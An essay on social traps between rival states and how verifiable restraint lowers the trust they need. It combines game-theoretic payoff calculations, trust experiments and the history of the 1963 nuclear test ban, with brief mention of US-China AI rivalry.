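# Escaping social traps between rival states through verifiable restraint

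## What a social trap between states is and how verification changes it

A social trap is a situation in which parties would all gain from cooperating but don't, because each expects the others not to. Rival states have met such traps most often over weapons. Two governments may both prefer that neither build a new missile, yet both build it because neither wants to be the only one to hold back. Arms control tries to escape the trap by agreement. Because no court or police force can enforce agreements between great powers, negotiators have relied on verification, which gives each party evidence that the others are complying, chiefly by making violations likely to be detected. The rivalry between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question of how far verification can substitute for trust.

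### Rewards and beliefs

The term "social trap" comes from the fish trap, which is easy to swim into and hard to leave. Platt (1973), in *Social Traps*, used it for cases where an immediate or personal reward conflicts with later consequences or with the good of the group. For example, herders who share a pasture each keep adding cows until the grass is gone. Platt illustrated arms races with an auction invented by the economist Martin Shubik. The auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the two highest bidders must both pay. Once someone has bid a dollar, the rival who bid 95 cents would lose that money by stopping, and so bids $1.05. From then on, both bid more than the prize is worth to avoid a larger loss. In one trial with play money, the bidding reached four dollars. Platt, following the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, saw the American and Soviet governments as bidders in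 such an auction, raising their bids by ten billion dollars at a time.

One of Platt's remedies was a higher authority that changes the rewards, as a game commission does when it sets bag limits for hunters. Two superpowers have no such authority over them, and Platt thought it might be harder to create one among two or three strong parties than among many.

*Social Traps and the Problem of Trust* (Rothstein 2005) emphasises people's beliefs about what others will do. In 1997 a senior Russian tax official told Rothstein that Russia collected only about 24 percent of the taxes that citizens owed according to their own returns; Sweden collected 98.7 percent. The official said most Russians understood that unpaid taxes meant no schools and no pensions, but they saw no point in being the only honest payer. Rothstein's other example, from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, is the taxi trade in Palermo.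 Drivers set up a radio dispatch centre in the early 1980s, but it collapsed because drivers lied about how close they were to the customer. Gambetta had no firm proof that many of them cheated, but the belief that most did was enough to make others leave, and all of them ended up with fewer fares and longer drives.

So people who know they would gain from cooperating stay trapped as long as their expectations of each other don't change. Rothstein traced these expectations partly to collective memory, a group's shared account of its past dealings with others. Good evidence may be enough to end a trap sustained by bad expectations, as in Rothstein's account, but if the rewards themselves favour cheating, as in Platt's, something has to change the rewards.

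### The security dilemma

Even when a state acts only to protect itself, it feeds its rivals' bad expectations. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states rarely have a measure like that available. Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. This is the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British correctly saw it as a weapon aimed at them, but they often overlooked that German trade and colonies had long been vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

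Governments that don't realize their own defensive measures can look threatening tend to treat the other side's alarm as evidence of guilt. Jervis gives the example of a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where US Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake: they were so alert to the security dilemma that they took Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

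### How much trust restraint requires

In 1903 a British army memorandum compared the outcomes of building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it alone built one and be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, each would spend a good deal of money to end up where it started. Jervis noticed that the memorandum left out the case in which neither built.

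With that case included, there are four outcomes, which a game can represent. Each side chooses between restraint, which means not building a capability it could otherwise pursue, and racing. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to one side, and the other side faces the same ones.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Joint restraint is the best outcome for everyone, and a side that is sure of the other's restraint has no reason to race. Suppose a government puts the probability that the other side will hold back at *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3.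 A government that puts the probability at 60 percent therefore races, even if it would much prefer to hold back.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analysed the general form of this game, in which each side fears that the other is a "bad type" who races whatever happens. With the payoffs above, peace is possible only if each side puts the chance that the other is a bad type at 1/3 or less. Suppose everyone knows that state A is peaceful, but A thinks state B is probably bad. A will race, and B, even if it is peaceful, will expect this and race too, so A's reputation for being peaceful doesn't prevent a race. Even when both sides trust each other enough for peace, they may still race, because racing is the best response to racing.

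If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each side then does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 4 if the other restrains and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both sides still prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but trust no longer helps, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would take advantage of it by racing.

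Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that both games are usually inadequate as models of world politics, and that theorists needed better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. This is a fair criticism of the payoff table alone, which includes no enforcement. The obvious additions are detection of violations and a response to them.

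### What detection changes

Suppose the two sides have an agreement, and if one races in secret, the other finds out with probability 0.8, early enough to respond and bring both to the payoff of 2 they would have had in an open race. The secret racer now gets 2 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2, an average of 2.2 instead of the 3 it got before. The side that kept the agreement gets 2 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.6 instead of 0.

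Restraint is now worth 4*p* + 1.6(1 − *p*), and racing is worth 2.2*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is worth more if 2.2*p* is greater than 0.4, so verification lowers the required trust from 0.67 to about 0.18. A government can now think that its rival will probably cheat and still do better by keeping the agreement.

Detection makes cheating less rewarding and being cheated less disastrous. Chayes (2021), in *Arms control and verification*, called these effects deterrence and reassurance, respectively. In the assurance game, most of the benefit comes from reassurance. If detection only reduced the cheat's reward, the required trust would fall no further than 0.53. If it only protected the victim, the required trust would be 0.29.

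In the prisoner's dilemma, detection must deter secret racing before trust can help. If racing alone pays 5 and the probability of detection is *d*, a secret racer expects 5 − 3*d*, which is less than the 4 from joint restraint only when *d* is above 1/3. Below that level, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice. Above it, the game becomes an assurance game, because each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to restrain. At *d* = 0.8, the secret racer expects 2.6, and the trust required for restraint is about 0.22.

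| Probability of detection and effective response | Trust required if racing alone pays 3 | Trust required if racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | no level is enough |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two columns start far apart but converge as verification improves. Which game the rivals are in, a point on which writers about AI disagree, therefore matters a great deal when verification is poor and hardly at all when it is very good, at least while the gain from cheating stays this modest. Both governments can also do this arithmetic and see that a system that makes restraint the better bet for one does the same for the other, which gives each a further reason to expect restraint from its rival.

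### Time, response and false alarms

All of this depends on detecting a violation early enough to respond. If a state discovers its rival's violation only after the rival has an unassailable lead, the first row of the table applies, however certain the evidence is.

It also depends on an effective response. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. He considered four possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. The model above assumes that the injured side responds with military measures to restore the situation, and that these always succeed. If the injured side detects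 80 percent of violations but can bring itself to act on only half of those it detects, the effective figure is 0.4. Required trust then climbs back to 0.46 in the assurance game and 0.86 in the prisoner's dilemma. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, called how to respond to violations the fundamental question of compliance. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, some American officials set this question aside in the missile talks with Moscow that began around 1970 because they assumed that the mere possibility of detection would deter violations.

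The last assumption is that false alarms are rare. Suppose that when both sides keep the agreement, one of them wrongly concludes one time in five that the other is cheating, and responds. Joint restraint is then worth 3.6 on average, and the trust required in the prisoner's dilemma with 0.8 detection rises from 0.22 to 0.29, which is tolerable for a single round.

Over many rounds, a misreading can be ruinous, and the damage depends on who knows about it. Suppose A holds back, but B's sensors show otherwise and B responds. A can attribute the response to error if it knows that B misread the situation; otherwise, it sees only a rival that has started to race. Acemoglu and Wolitzky modelled this kind of sequence with players who consider only the current round. When misreadings were public, two peaceful sides always eventually recognised each other as peaceful and settled into peace. When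 misreadings were private, the two sides could stop learning about each other and stay in conflict permanently, and the chance of this remained substantial even when misreadings were very rare. This is a strong argument for giving treaty partners a place to tell each other what they think they have seen.

Watching each other more closely may not help rival states. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* recounts Xenophon's story of the Greek army leaving Persia some 2,400 years ago. The more carefully the Greeks and Persians observed one another, the more mistrust grew, until the Greek commander asked his counterpart for a meeting to end the suspicions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's analysis gives a rough idea of how accurate observation must be to help. If one side in the assurance game moves first, and the other observes that move perfectly and answers in kind, the first mover needs a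 trust level of only 1/2, compared with 2/3 when they move blind. The advantage disappears if the watcher mistakes restraint for racing a quarter of the time, and at higher error rates it is better to move blind.

### Repeated dealings and the decisive round

States usually deal with each other more than once, and repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the version with a payoff of 5 is played every year, and each side restrains itself until the other cheats, then races for good. A cheat gains 1 in the year of cheating (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later year (2 instead of 4). If the chance that each year leads to another is above 1/3, the expected losses exceed the gain, so restraint is in both sides' interest. Political scientists call this effect of later rounds the shadow of the future. It works only if the players can tell cooperation from defection,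 which Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, listed among the conditions for reciprocity. Verification therefore supports cooperation in repeated play as well as in a single round.

Platt's colleagues at the University of Michigan had student volunteers play thousands of such games for real money, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. Pairs generally locked into steady cooperation or steady conflict, and the outcome seemed to depend critically on the first few plays. Once one player kept defecting and making money at the other's expense, the other found it nearly impossible to keep cooperating. Jervis used the same logic to suggest breaking one large deal into a series of small ones. Each side can then see how the other behaved before it risks more, and the loss from a single betrayal is small compared with the value of continued cooperation.

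Repeated play fails to sustain cooperation if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the final round, so both defect there. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rothstein raised this objection to repeated play as a general solution in *Trust, social dilemmas, and the strategic construction of collective memories*. States usually avoid the problem because they do not know when their dealings will end.

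The states do not escape the trap if one round could settle the contest. A state that expects a single successful violation to give it a decisive and permanent lead has no later rounds to fear, and the prize for cheating is far larger than 5. The probability of detection must exceed 0.75 to deter cheating when the prize is 10, and 0.89 when it is 20. The loss to the side left behind grows as well. If racing alone brings 10 and restraining alone brings −10, then even with 90 percent detection, each side will choose restraint only if it thinks the other is at least as likely as not to keep its word.

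Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, and that states find it much easier to trust when they would remain secure even if cheated. The American debate around 1950 over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb was essentially about whether the United States was such a state. Opponents of a crash programme believed the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates answered, in words Jervis quotes, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

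### Trust in intentions and confidence in evidence

Trust in a rival's intentions is separate from confidence in the evidence that verification provides. Trust, reflected in *p* in the calculations above, is a belief about what the rival wants and what it would do if nobody were looking. Confidence, reflected in *d*, is a belief about what sensors and inspectors would find if the rival cheated. A high *d* lets a government manage with a low *p*, but not with a *p* of zero. In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) kept the two beliefs separate when working out how to design a verification system, and found that the best design depends on how likely the partner is to be of a type that detection can deter, since some partners may not be.

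Both beliefs matter whenever an alarm goes off. Suppose a system catches 80 percent of violations and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. A government that put the chance of cheating at 30 percent beforehand should raise it to 87 percent after an alarm, but one that started at 2 percent should raise it to only 25 percent. The same alarm should nearly convince a suspicious government, while a trusting one should conclude that it is probably false. This leads to an odd result, which O'Neill contrasts in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* with American officials' wish for unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. A better system gives inspectors more reason to believe a suspicious reading but also more reason to doubt it, because the other side would hardly dare to cheat in front of equipment that good. A system can therefore deter more violations and still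 produce more ambiguous evidence.

Evidence of restraint also covers only the period in which it was gathered. Jervis warned that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other state will not turn aggressive later, under new leaders or with new opportunities. Inspection does relieve present worries and give some warning of future ones.

### Satellites and inspectors

Governments have collected such evidence mainly in two ways. The first is national technical means, the satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors that a state uses to check another state's compliance without entering its territory. The Heritage Foundation lists several used in the Cold War, including photographic and infrared satellites, radar on land, ships and aircraft, and satellites that intercept electronic signals. By the late 1960s these had improved so much that American officials began to discuss limits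 they would have thought impossible to check ten years earlier. Chayes explains that satellites worked well because the nuclear systems of the period were large and fixed, so pictures from orbit gave an adequate estimate of what each side had.

Activities that satellites cannot see require on-site inspection, in which representatives of the other party or of an international body examine a facility in person. The host must concede much more to allow this. In *Verification* (1985), Allan Krass, writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, summed up the early nuclear negotiations as a clash over whether disarmament or verification should come first. The United States regarded promises to disarm as empty gestures without adequate verification, while the Soviet Union regarded inspection without disarmament as little better than espionage.

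Both positions reflected a real problem. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is keeping its word may also see what an enemy would need to attack it. Scholars call this the transparency-security trade-off. It lowers the payoff to restraint, which the tables above hold constant at 4. *When the world's at stake*, a recent War on the Rocks article on arms control for AI, argues that the problem reinforces itself because each added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, efforts to limit the exposure leave some doubt, and domestic opponents of an agreement can use that doubt to demand more assurance.

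## What broken promises do to later trust

The Russian tax official who described his country's trap to Rothstein in 1997 then asked how a country gets from the Russian situation to the Swedish one. Rothstein admitted that he didn't know. In an early account of the conversation, he wrote that the Russian government received 28 percent of the taxes it was owed, slightly more than the figure in his later book. The official told him that Russians distrusted the tax authority as well as each other, and expected its staff to pocket much of the money. The authority's more than 100,000 officials were in a trap of their own. Most would have given up bribes if they had been sure that nearly all their colleagues would do the same.

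Understanding a social trap is not enough to escape it, because each person still needs a reason to think that the others will change too. Conversation can provide that reason in a small group, and experiments have found that it raises cooperation, but 100,000 officials cannot all talk to one another. Stricter policing requires honest judges and police, who are hard to find where bribery is common. Rothstein quotes the political scientist Mark Lichbach, who concluded that every solution to the problem of cooperation presupposes at least one other solution. Two rival governments can talk to each other, but they have no police above them, and each remembers what happened the last time the other made a promise.

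### Memories that leaders make

Rothstein (2000), in *Trust, Social Dilemmas and Collective Memories*, argued that escaping a trap requires a change in collective memory, which he called the possible missing link in game-theoretical explanations of cooperation. In his theory, collective memory consists of a group's beliefs about who they are, who the others are, and what the others will do if trusted. Nobody can know thousands of strangers, so political leaders and intellectuals compete to shape these beliefs. One of his examples is the story of Masada, where Jewish rebels are said to have chosen death over surrender to Rome. According to the sociologist Nachman Ben-Yehuda, Israeli leaders and scholars promoted a largely invented version of it from the 1940s to encourage national pride. If people make such memories for political purposes, other people can remake them, and a society isn't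 stuck with the distrust it inherited.

Sweden is Bo Rothstein's example of a successful change. In the 1920s the country had some of the worst strikes and lockouts in the world. In May 1931 soldiers fired on a march against strikebreakers in Ådalen, in the north, and killed five people. The Social Democrats took office the next year, and in 1938 the trade union confederation and the employers' federation signed the Saltsjöbaden Agreement, which set procedures for negotiation and limits on industrial action. Unions and employers later took a direct part in making public policy. Russell Sage Foundation's *Bo Rothstein*, a notice of his research, describes a system that worked for a long time and then almost completely vanished. On Rothstein's theory, Swedish leaders could choose to use the Ådalen deaths as proof that the other side would never deal fairly or as a warning of where open conflict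 led.

The dates fit this theory poorly. Few people spoke seriously of a "Swedish model" before the late 1950s, and Engelsberg Ideas' *The third way* doubts that many Swedes in 1938 saw the agreement as a historic step. If the agreement only later came to be seen as a founding moment, that view can't explain why cooperation began. After 1968, radical groups attacked the agreement as class collaboration. Incomes also became much more equal in the 1930s and 1940s, which may have made trust easier whatever leaders said about the past. The Swedish case is good evidence that people rework their memories, but weaker evidence that they did so before cooperation began.

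Rothstein also claimed that impartial institutions create trust between the people who live under them. In a 1996 survey of 1,760 Swedes, people with more confidence in the police and the courts tended to trust other people more. The correlation was 0.18 for both institutions, compared with 0.08 for banks, unions and the armed forces. Rothstein's explanation is that police and courts catch cheats, so people who think they do this fairly and effectively can expect strangers to be deterred from cheating. Treaty inspectors might do the same for states, provided both sides consider them fair. But 0.18 is a weak correlation, corresponding to about 3 percent of the variation in people's trust, and Rothstein acknowledged that trusting other people could instead increase confidence in institutions.

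Rothstein (2005), in *Trust and collective memories*, conceded that he had found no good explanation of how impartial institutions arise or survive among people who have every incentive to corrupt them. Rothstein (2005), in *The transition from mistrust to trust*, added that moves from deep mistrust to trust, such as one between Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, are rare, and are hard to document because the change takes place in people's beliefs. Laboratory experiments can at least measure how such beliefs change from one round to the next.

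### Selfish acts and lies

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, tested whether a selfish act does more lasting damage when a lie comes with it. Their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, received $6 in each of seven rounds. They could keep the money or pass it to a partner, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The partner, who was fictitious, returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a note falsely saying that the partner would return $12. Before round 3, some participants received a promise of $9 in every round, some an apology, some both and some neither.

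Among people who got no message before round 3, an estimated 89 percent or so of those who had seen only selfish behaviour would pass the money in the long run, compared with about 52 percent of those who had also been lied to. The two groups were equally wary in round 3, and the difference emerged only as their partner kept behaving well. The table gives the estimated effects, in percentage points, on the share of people who passed the money.

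| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lies, no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| New promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| New promise after earlier lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |

When a partner had been selfish but had not lied, a promise had a large immediate effect on trust. It made no difference in the long run, because by then the partner's conduct had restored trust anyway. The same promise from a known liar had almost no effect at first, when it was most needed. An apology had no significant effect in either group.

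Schweitzer and colleagues concluded that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. Their experiment had only four rounds of good behaviour before the last one, and the long-run figures extrapolate from those rounds, so "never" is too strong. The lies also led the people who received them to pass the money 35 percentage points more often than the others in round 2. They therefore lost more of it, and the loss itself may explain some of their later caution. However, participants who had trusted early, and so were betrayed, tended to recover their trust faster than the rest.

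The apology was short and offered no explanation or compensation. An earlier experiment by Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan, which Schweitzer and colleagues cite, found that apologies and offers of penance did restore cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust* (Tomlinson, 2012) also separated apologies from promises and reported a significant interaction between them, so an apology may work differently when a promise comes with it.

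Trust was easier to rebuild in this experiment than it usually is, because participants learned after every round what their partner would have returned, even if they had kept their money. Outside the laboratory, people who feel betrayed often break off contact and never find out whether the other party has reformed. Verification can give a government information similar to what these participants had, letting it see how the other side behaves without having to trust it first.

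### Violations that may be accidents

The fictitious partner's lies made it obvious that he kept the money on purpose, but states often have to judge acts that could be either deliberate or mistaken. A unit may ignore its orders, or a sensor may give a false reading. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, created this uncertainty in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 384 participants at Harvard. After each round, a pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another. In the main version, the computer reversed each intended move with a probability of 1/8; in two others, the error rates were 1/16 and zero. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session.

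From the players' choices, the researchers estimated how many were using each of a number of simple strategies. They then simulated what each strategy would earn against that mix of opponents. These are the average points per game for six of the strategies at the 1/8 error rate:

| Strategy | Partner gains 3 | Partner gains 4 | Partner gains 5 | Partner gains 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
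| Stop cooperating for good after any defection | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Copy the partner's last move (tit for tat) | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Stop for good after two successive rounds with a defection | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Defect twice after the partner defects twice in a row | 1.86 | 8.89 | 14.72 | 29.62 |
| Defect once after the partner defects twice in a row | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |

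When cooperation brought little benefit, constant defection earned the most. At the three higher benefit levels, the best strategy people actually used was to tolerate a first defection. The best response to a second defection became milder as the benefit grew, going from ending cooperation permanently to two rounds of punishment, then to one.

At this error rate, two players who always intend to cooperate have a 77 percent chance of getting through one round without an accident, but only a 12 percent chance of getting through eight. A player who never forgives will therefore almost certainly end up fighting a well-meaning partner. Tit for tat does better, but one accident can start a cycle in which the players take turns punishing each other until another accident stops it. Waiting for a second defection before retaliating avoids most of this and still catches real cheats quickly. Suppose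 four in five partners are cooperators and the rest always defect. If a new partner defects on the first move, there is a 36 percent chance that the partner is a cooperator who defected by accident. After two defections in a row, that chance falls to about 8 percent.

The players seemed to understand that a defection could be an accident. In the sessions with the largest benefit from cooperation, they continued to cooperate after a partner's first defection 42 percent of the time when accidents were impossible, 77 percent when the error rate was 1/16 and 66 percent when it was 1/8. Many said afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to error.

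Patient players can be exploited, because a cheat can pass off a deliberate violation as an accident. Some players reported trying this. In the three versions where cooperation was worthwhile, opening with a defection and then cooperating leniently would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used, though hardly anyone thought of it. Permanent suspicion reduced earnings far more than patience did. When the benefit of cooperation was largest, an estimated 23 percent of players always defected, and they could expect to earn 29 percent less than players using the most successful strategy. Many of them had almost never tried cooperating, so they had no chance to find out that it would earn them more.

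These findings have held up fairly well. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments, including this one. They got a significant result in the original direction for 11 of them, and the effects averaged 66 percent of the original size. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this experiment as successfully replicated. Evans and Sesmero, in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, added noise to the payoffs instead of the moves. Cooperation fell, apparently because players misjudged what their partners had done.

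Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested whether players cooperate more when they can tell each other what they meant to do. The experiment had 312 participants in Nottingham and again used an error rate of 1/8. In half the sessions, players had to send a message each round stating which move they had chosen, and they could lie. When the benefit of cooperating was twice its cost, the messages raised first-round cooperation from 47 to 60 percent. When the benefit was only one and a half times the cost, the messages lowered first-round cooperation from 39 to 28 percent, and players lied more often. Arechar and colleagues suggest that a claim of good intentions isn't credible from someone with little reason to cooperate, and that hearing it may make people more suspicious. A government that says its treaty violation was an accident will probably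 meet the same reaction unless its rival can see that the government gains from the treaty.

### From individuals to states

Unlike national leaders, the participants in these experiments had no predecessor, foreign ministry or election to win. A change of leader can help after a betrayal, because the new leader can blame the old one and start again. But it can also interrupt trust that took years to build. When George H. W. Bush succeeded Ronald Reagan in 1989, his administration paused to review its policy towards the Soviet Union, although Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had already met repeatedly and signed a major arms treaty.

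States also remember for longer than individuals do. American and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, in 1953. Iranian politicians still cite the coup as a reason not to trust Washington, although the monarchy that gained from it fell in 1979 and the officials who planned it left office long ago. In 2013, the release of CIA documents acknowledging the agency's role gave them more to cite. Archives can also correct a false memory, but a politician who opposes an agreement has little reason to look for the correction. Forgiving a defection is also riskier for a president than it was for a player in Fudenberg's experiment, who risked a few points. The opposition may call the president naive, even when forgiveness is the better bet for the country.

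The political scientist Deborah Larson argued in *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997) that such suspicion kept the United States and the Soviet Union from reaching several agreements that both wanted. Each side tended to explain the other's concessions as tricks or signs of weakness, so no concession could count as evidence of good faith. In May 1955, the Soviet government accepted large parts of a Western disarmament plan, but within months the Americans had put their own earlier proposals on hold. Larson thought conciliatory acts could break the pattern if they required sacrifices that a hostile state wouldn't make as a trick, an idea that played a part in the 1963 test ban. Her argument is weak in that it relies on events that never happened. Soviet leaders in 1955 may have accepted the plan because they expected the West to back away from it.

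Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) puts more weight on personal contact. It argues that leaders who meet face to face can form a bond that changes how each interprets the other's actions, as Reagan and Gorbachev did. The bond doesn't automatically extend to the institutions behind them. In another of Wheeler's cases, the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, took a bus to Lahore in February 1999 to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. That spring, India discovered that Pakistani troops had occupied positions on its side of the Line of Control in Kargil, Kashmir, and the two countries fought a short war. How much Sharif knew beforehand is still disputed. Even if he was sincere in Lahore, India needed to know what his army was doing.

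Realists, who hold that states must look after their own security because nobody else will, draw a harsher conclusion from such cases. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no government can be certain of another's intentions, which may also change, so a prudent one prepares for what its rivals are able to do. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), tested a related claim, that power matters more to credibility than reputation does, against the records of several crises. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly threatened Western rights in Berlin and then let his deadlines pass. American officials continued to take his threats seriously because Soviet military power was growing, although they should have stopped believing him if reputation mattered most.

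Press's evidence concerns threats and may not apply to promises. Capabilities alone can't explain whom states fear. Alexander Wendt pointed out in the 1990s that Americans worried less about 500 British nuclear weapons than about five North Korean ones. Officials judge a country's interests partly by how it has behaved, so past behavior still matters even if, as a realist can argue, Britain worries Americans less because it shares their interests. The realist argument is most persuasive when a rival could gain a great deal from a single betrayal, because even a long record of honesty then offers little protection.

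## The 1963 nuclear test ban: small steps and a ban limited to what could be checked

When American officials negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in 1963, they had two recent reasons to distrust Soviet promises. In 1961 the Soviet Union had ended an informal halt to testing after secretly preparing new tests, and in 1962 its diplomats had denied that it was putting missiles in Cuba. The two governments still signed a treaty that summer, after exchanging a series of small concessions and leaving out the kind of test they could not agree on how to check.

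### A moratorium without inspection

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only nuclear powers, stopped testing while their diplomats negotiated in Geneva. They had no treaty or inspectors, and each could resume testing at any time. In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume but promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, a Western ally that had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

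At the end of August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and the first explosion came within two days. More than fifty followed in about two months, including a 50-megaton bomb, still the largest ever exploded. Khrushchev had arguably broken no binding promise, but a series that big takes months to prepare. President Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that the Soviets had been preparing it while negotiating, and that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

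The denials about Cuba were plainer lies. In September 1962 the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union had no need to station nuclear weapons in any other country, including Cuba. On 18 October the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured Kennedy at the White House that Soviet military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Kennedy had seen aerial photographs of the missile sites two days earlier. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had given similar assurances in good faith, because Moscow had not told him about the missiles.

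Aircraft and ships also allowed the two sides to end the crisis without trusting each other. Fidel Castro refused to let United Nations inspectors into Cuba, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships and American pilots counted them.

### Osgood's plan

The psychologist Charles Osgood had been working on a way for two such governments to begin cooperating. *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) set out his plan, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side makes a small concession without waiting for a bargain and invites the other to reply. These are its main rules:

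| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Declare a general policy of reducing tension, and present each step as part of it | The rival is less likely to take a single concession for a trick or a sign of weakness |
| Announce each step before taking it | Everyone can compare the words with the deeds |
| Invite a reply, but let the rival choose its form | The rival can pick a step that it can afford |
| Carry out each step on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing | This builds a record of honesty |
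| Continue for some time without a reply | A suspicious government needs time to change its mind |
| Choose steps that the rival can check for itself | The rival does not have to take anyone's word |
| Keep enough nuclear and conventional force to deter an attack | A failed step does little harm |
| Meet any attempt at exploitation with a firm but limited response | Conciliation does not become an invitation to cheat |
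| Vary the kind and place of the steps | No one area of defence becomes weak |
| Take a larger step when the rival replies | The risk grows only as the evidence does |

Osgood's plan follows the same logic as Jervis's advice to break a large deal into small ones, but it also addresses how to begin when neither side will go first. A concession works best as a costly signal, one that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. The plan's weakness is that it has a government begin with concessions so safe that almost any state could make them, whatever its aims.

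### The exchange of 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni traced what followed in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet government stopped jamming Western broadcasts. At the United Nations, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending observers to Yemen, and the United States dropped its objection to full status for Hungary's delegation. On 15 June Khrushchev welcomed Kennedy's initiative and announced that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on 20 June to set up a direct communications link, and they signed the test ban in August.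 In the autumn Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the moon and approved a sale of wheat to the Soviet Union.

Etzioni thought these gestures mattered mostly for their psychological effect, since the United States had just finished a large series of tests and needed time to analyse the results, and the Soviet Union was probably phasing out its bombers anyway. By late autumn the exchange had slowed. In Etzioni's account, American officials worried that public hopes were too high, West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. According to an account from Harvard's Belfer Center, however, President Johnson continued the exchange with further reciprocal steps that Etzioni missed. Steps in this period included cuts to defence budgets, the production of nuclear material for weapons and the number of troops at the front in Central Europe.

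### Tests of the plan in the laboratory

Psychologists have repeated small versions of the 1963 exchange in experiments. Svenn Lindskold reviewed these experiments in 1978 and found support for most of Osgood's rules taken singly, especially for announcing a cooperative move and then carrying it out. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) tested a fuller version of Osgood's strategy on 96 people. Each played against a simulated player who cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. In the next ten, the simulated player either continued this pattern or announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy that included some retaliation. In the last ten, it always cooperated with both groups, so any remaining difference between them had to come from what they had seen earlier. In experiments of this kind, Lindskold and his collaborators generally found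 that people cooperated more after the announced strategy.

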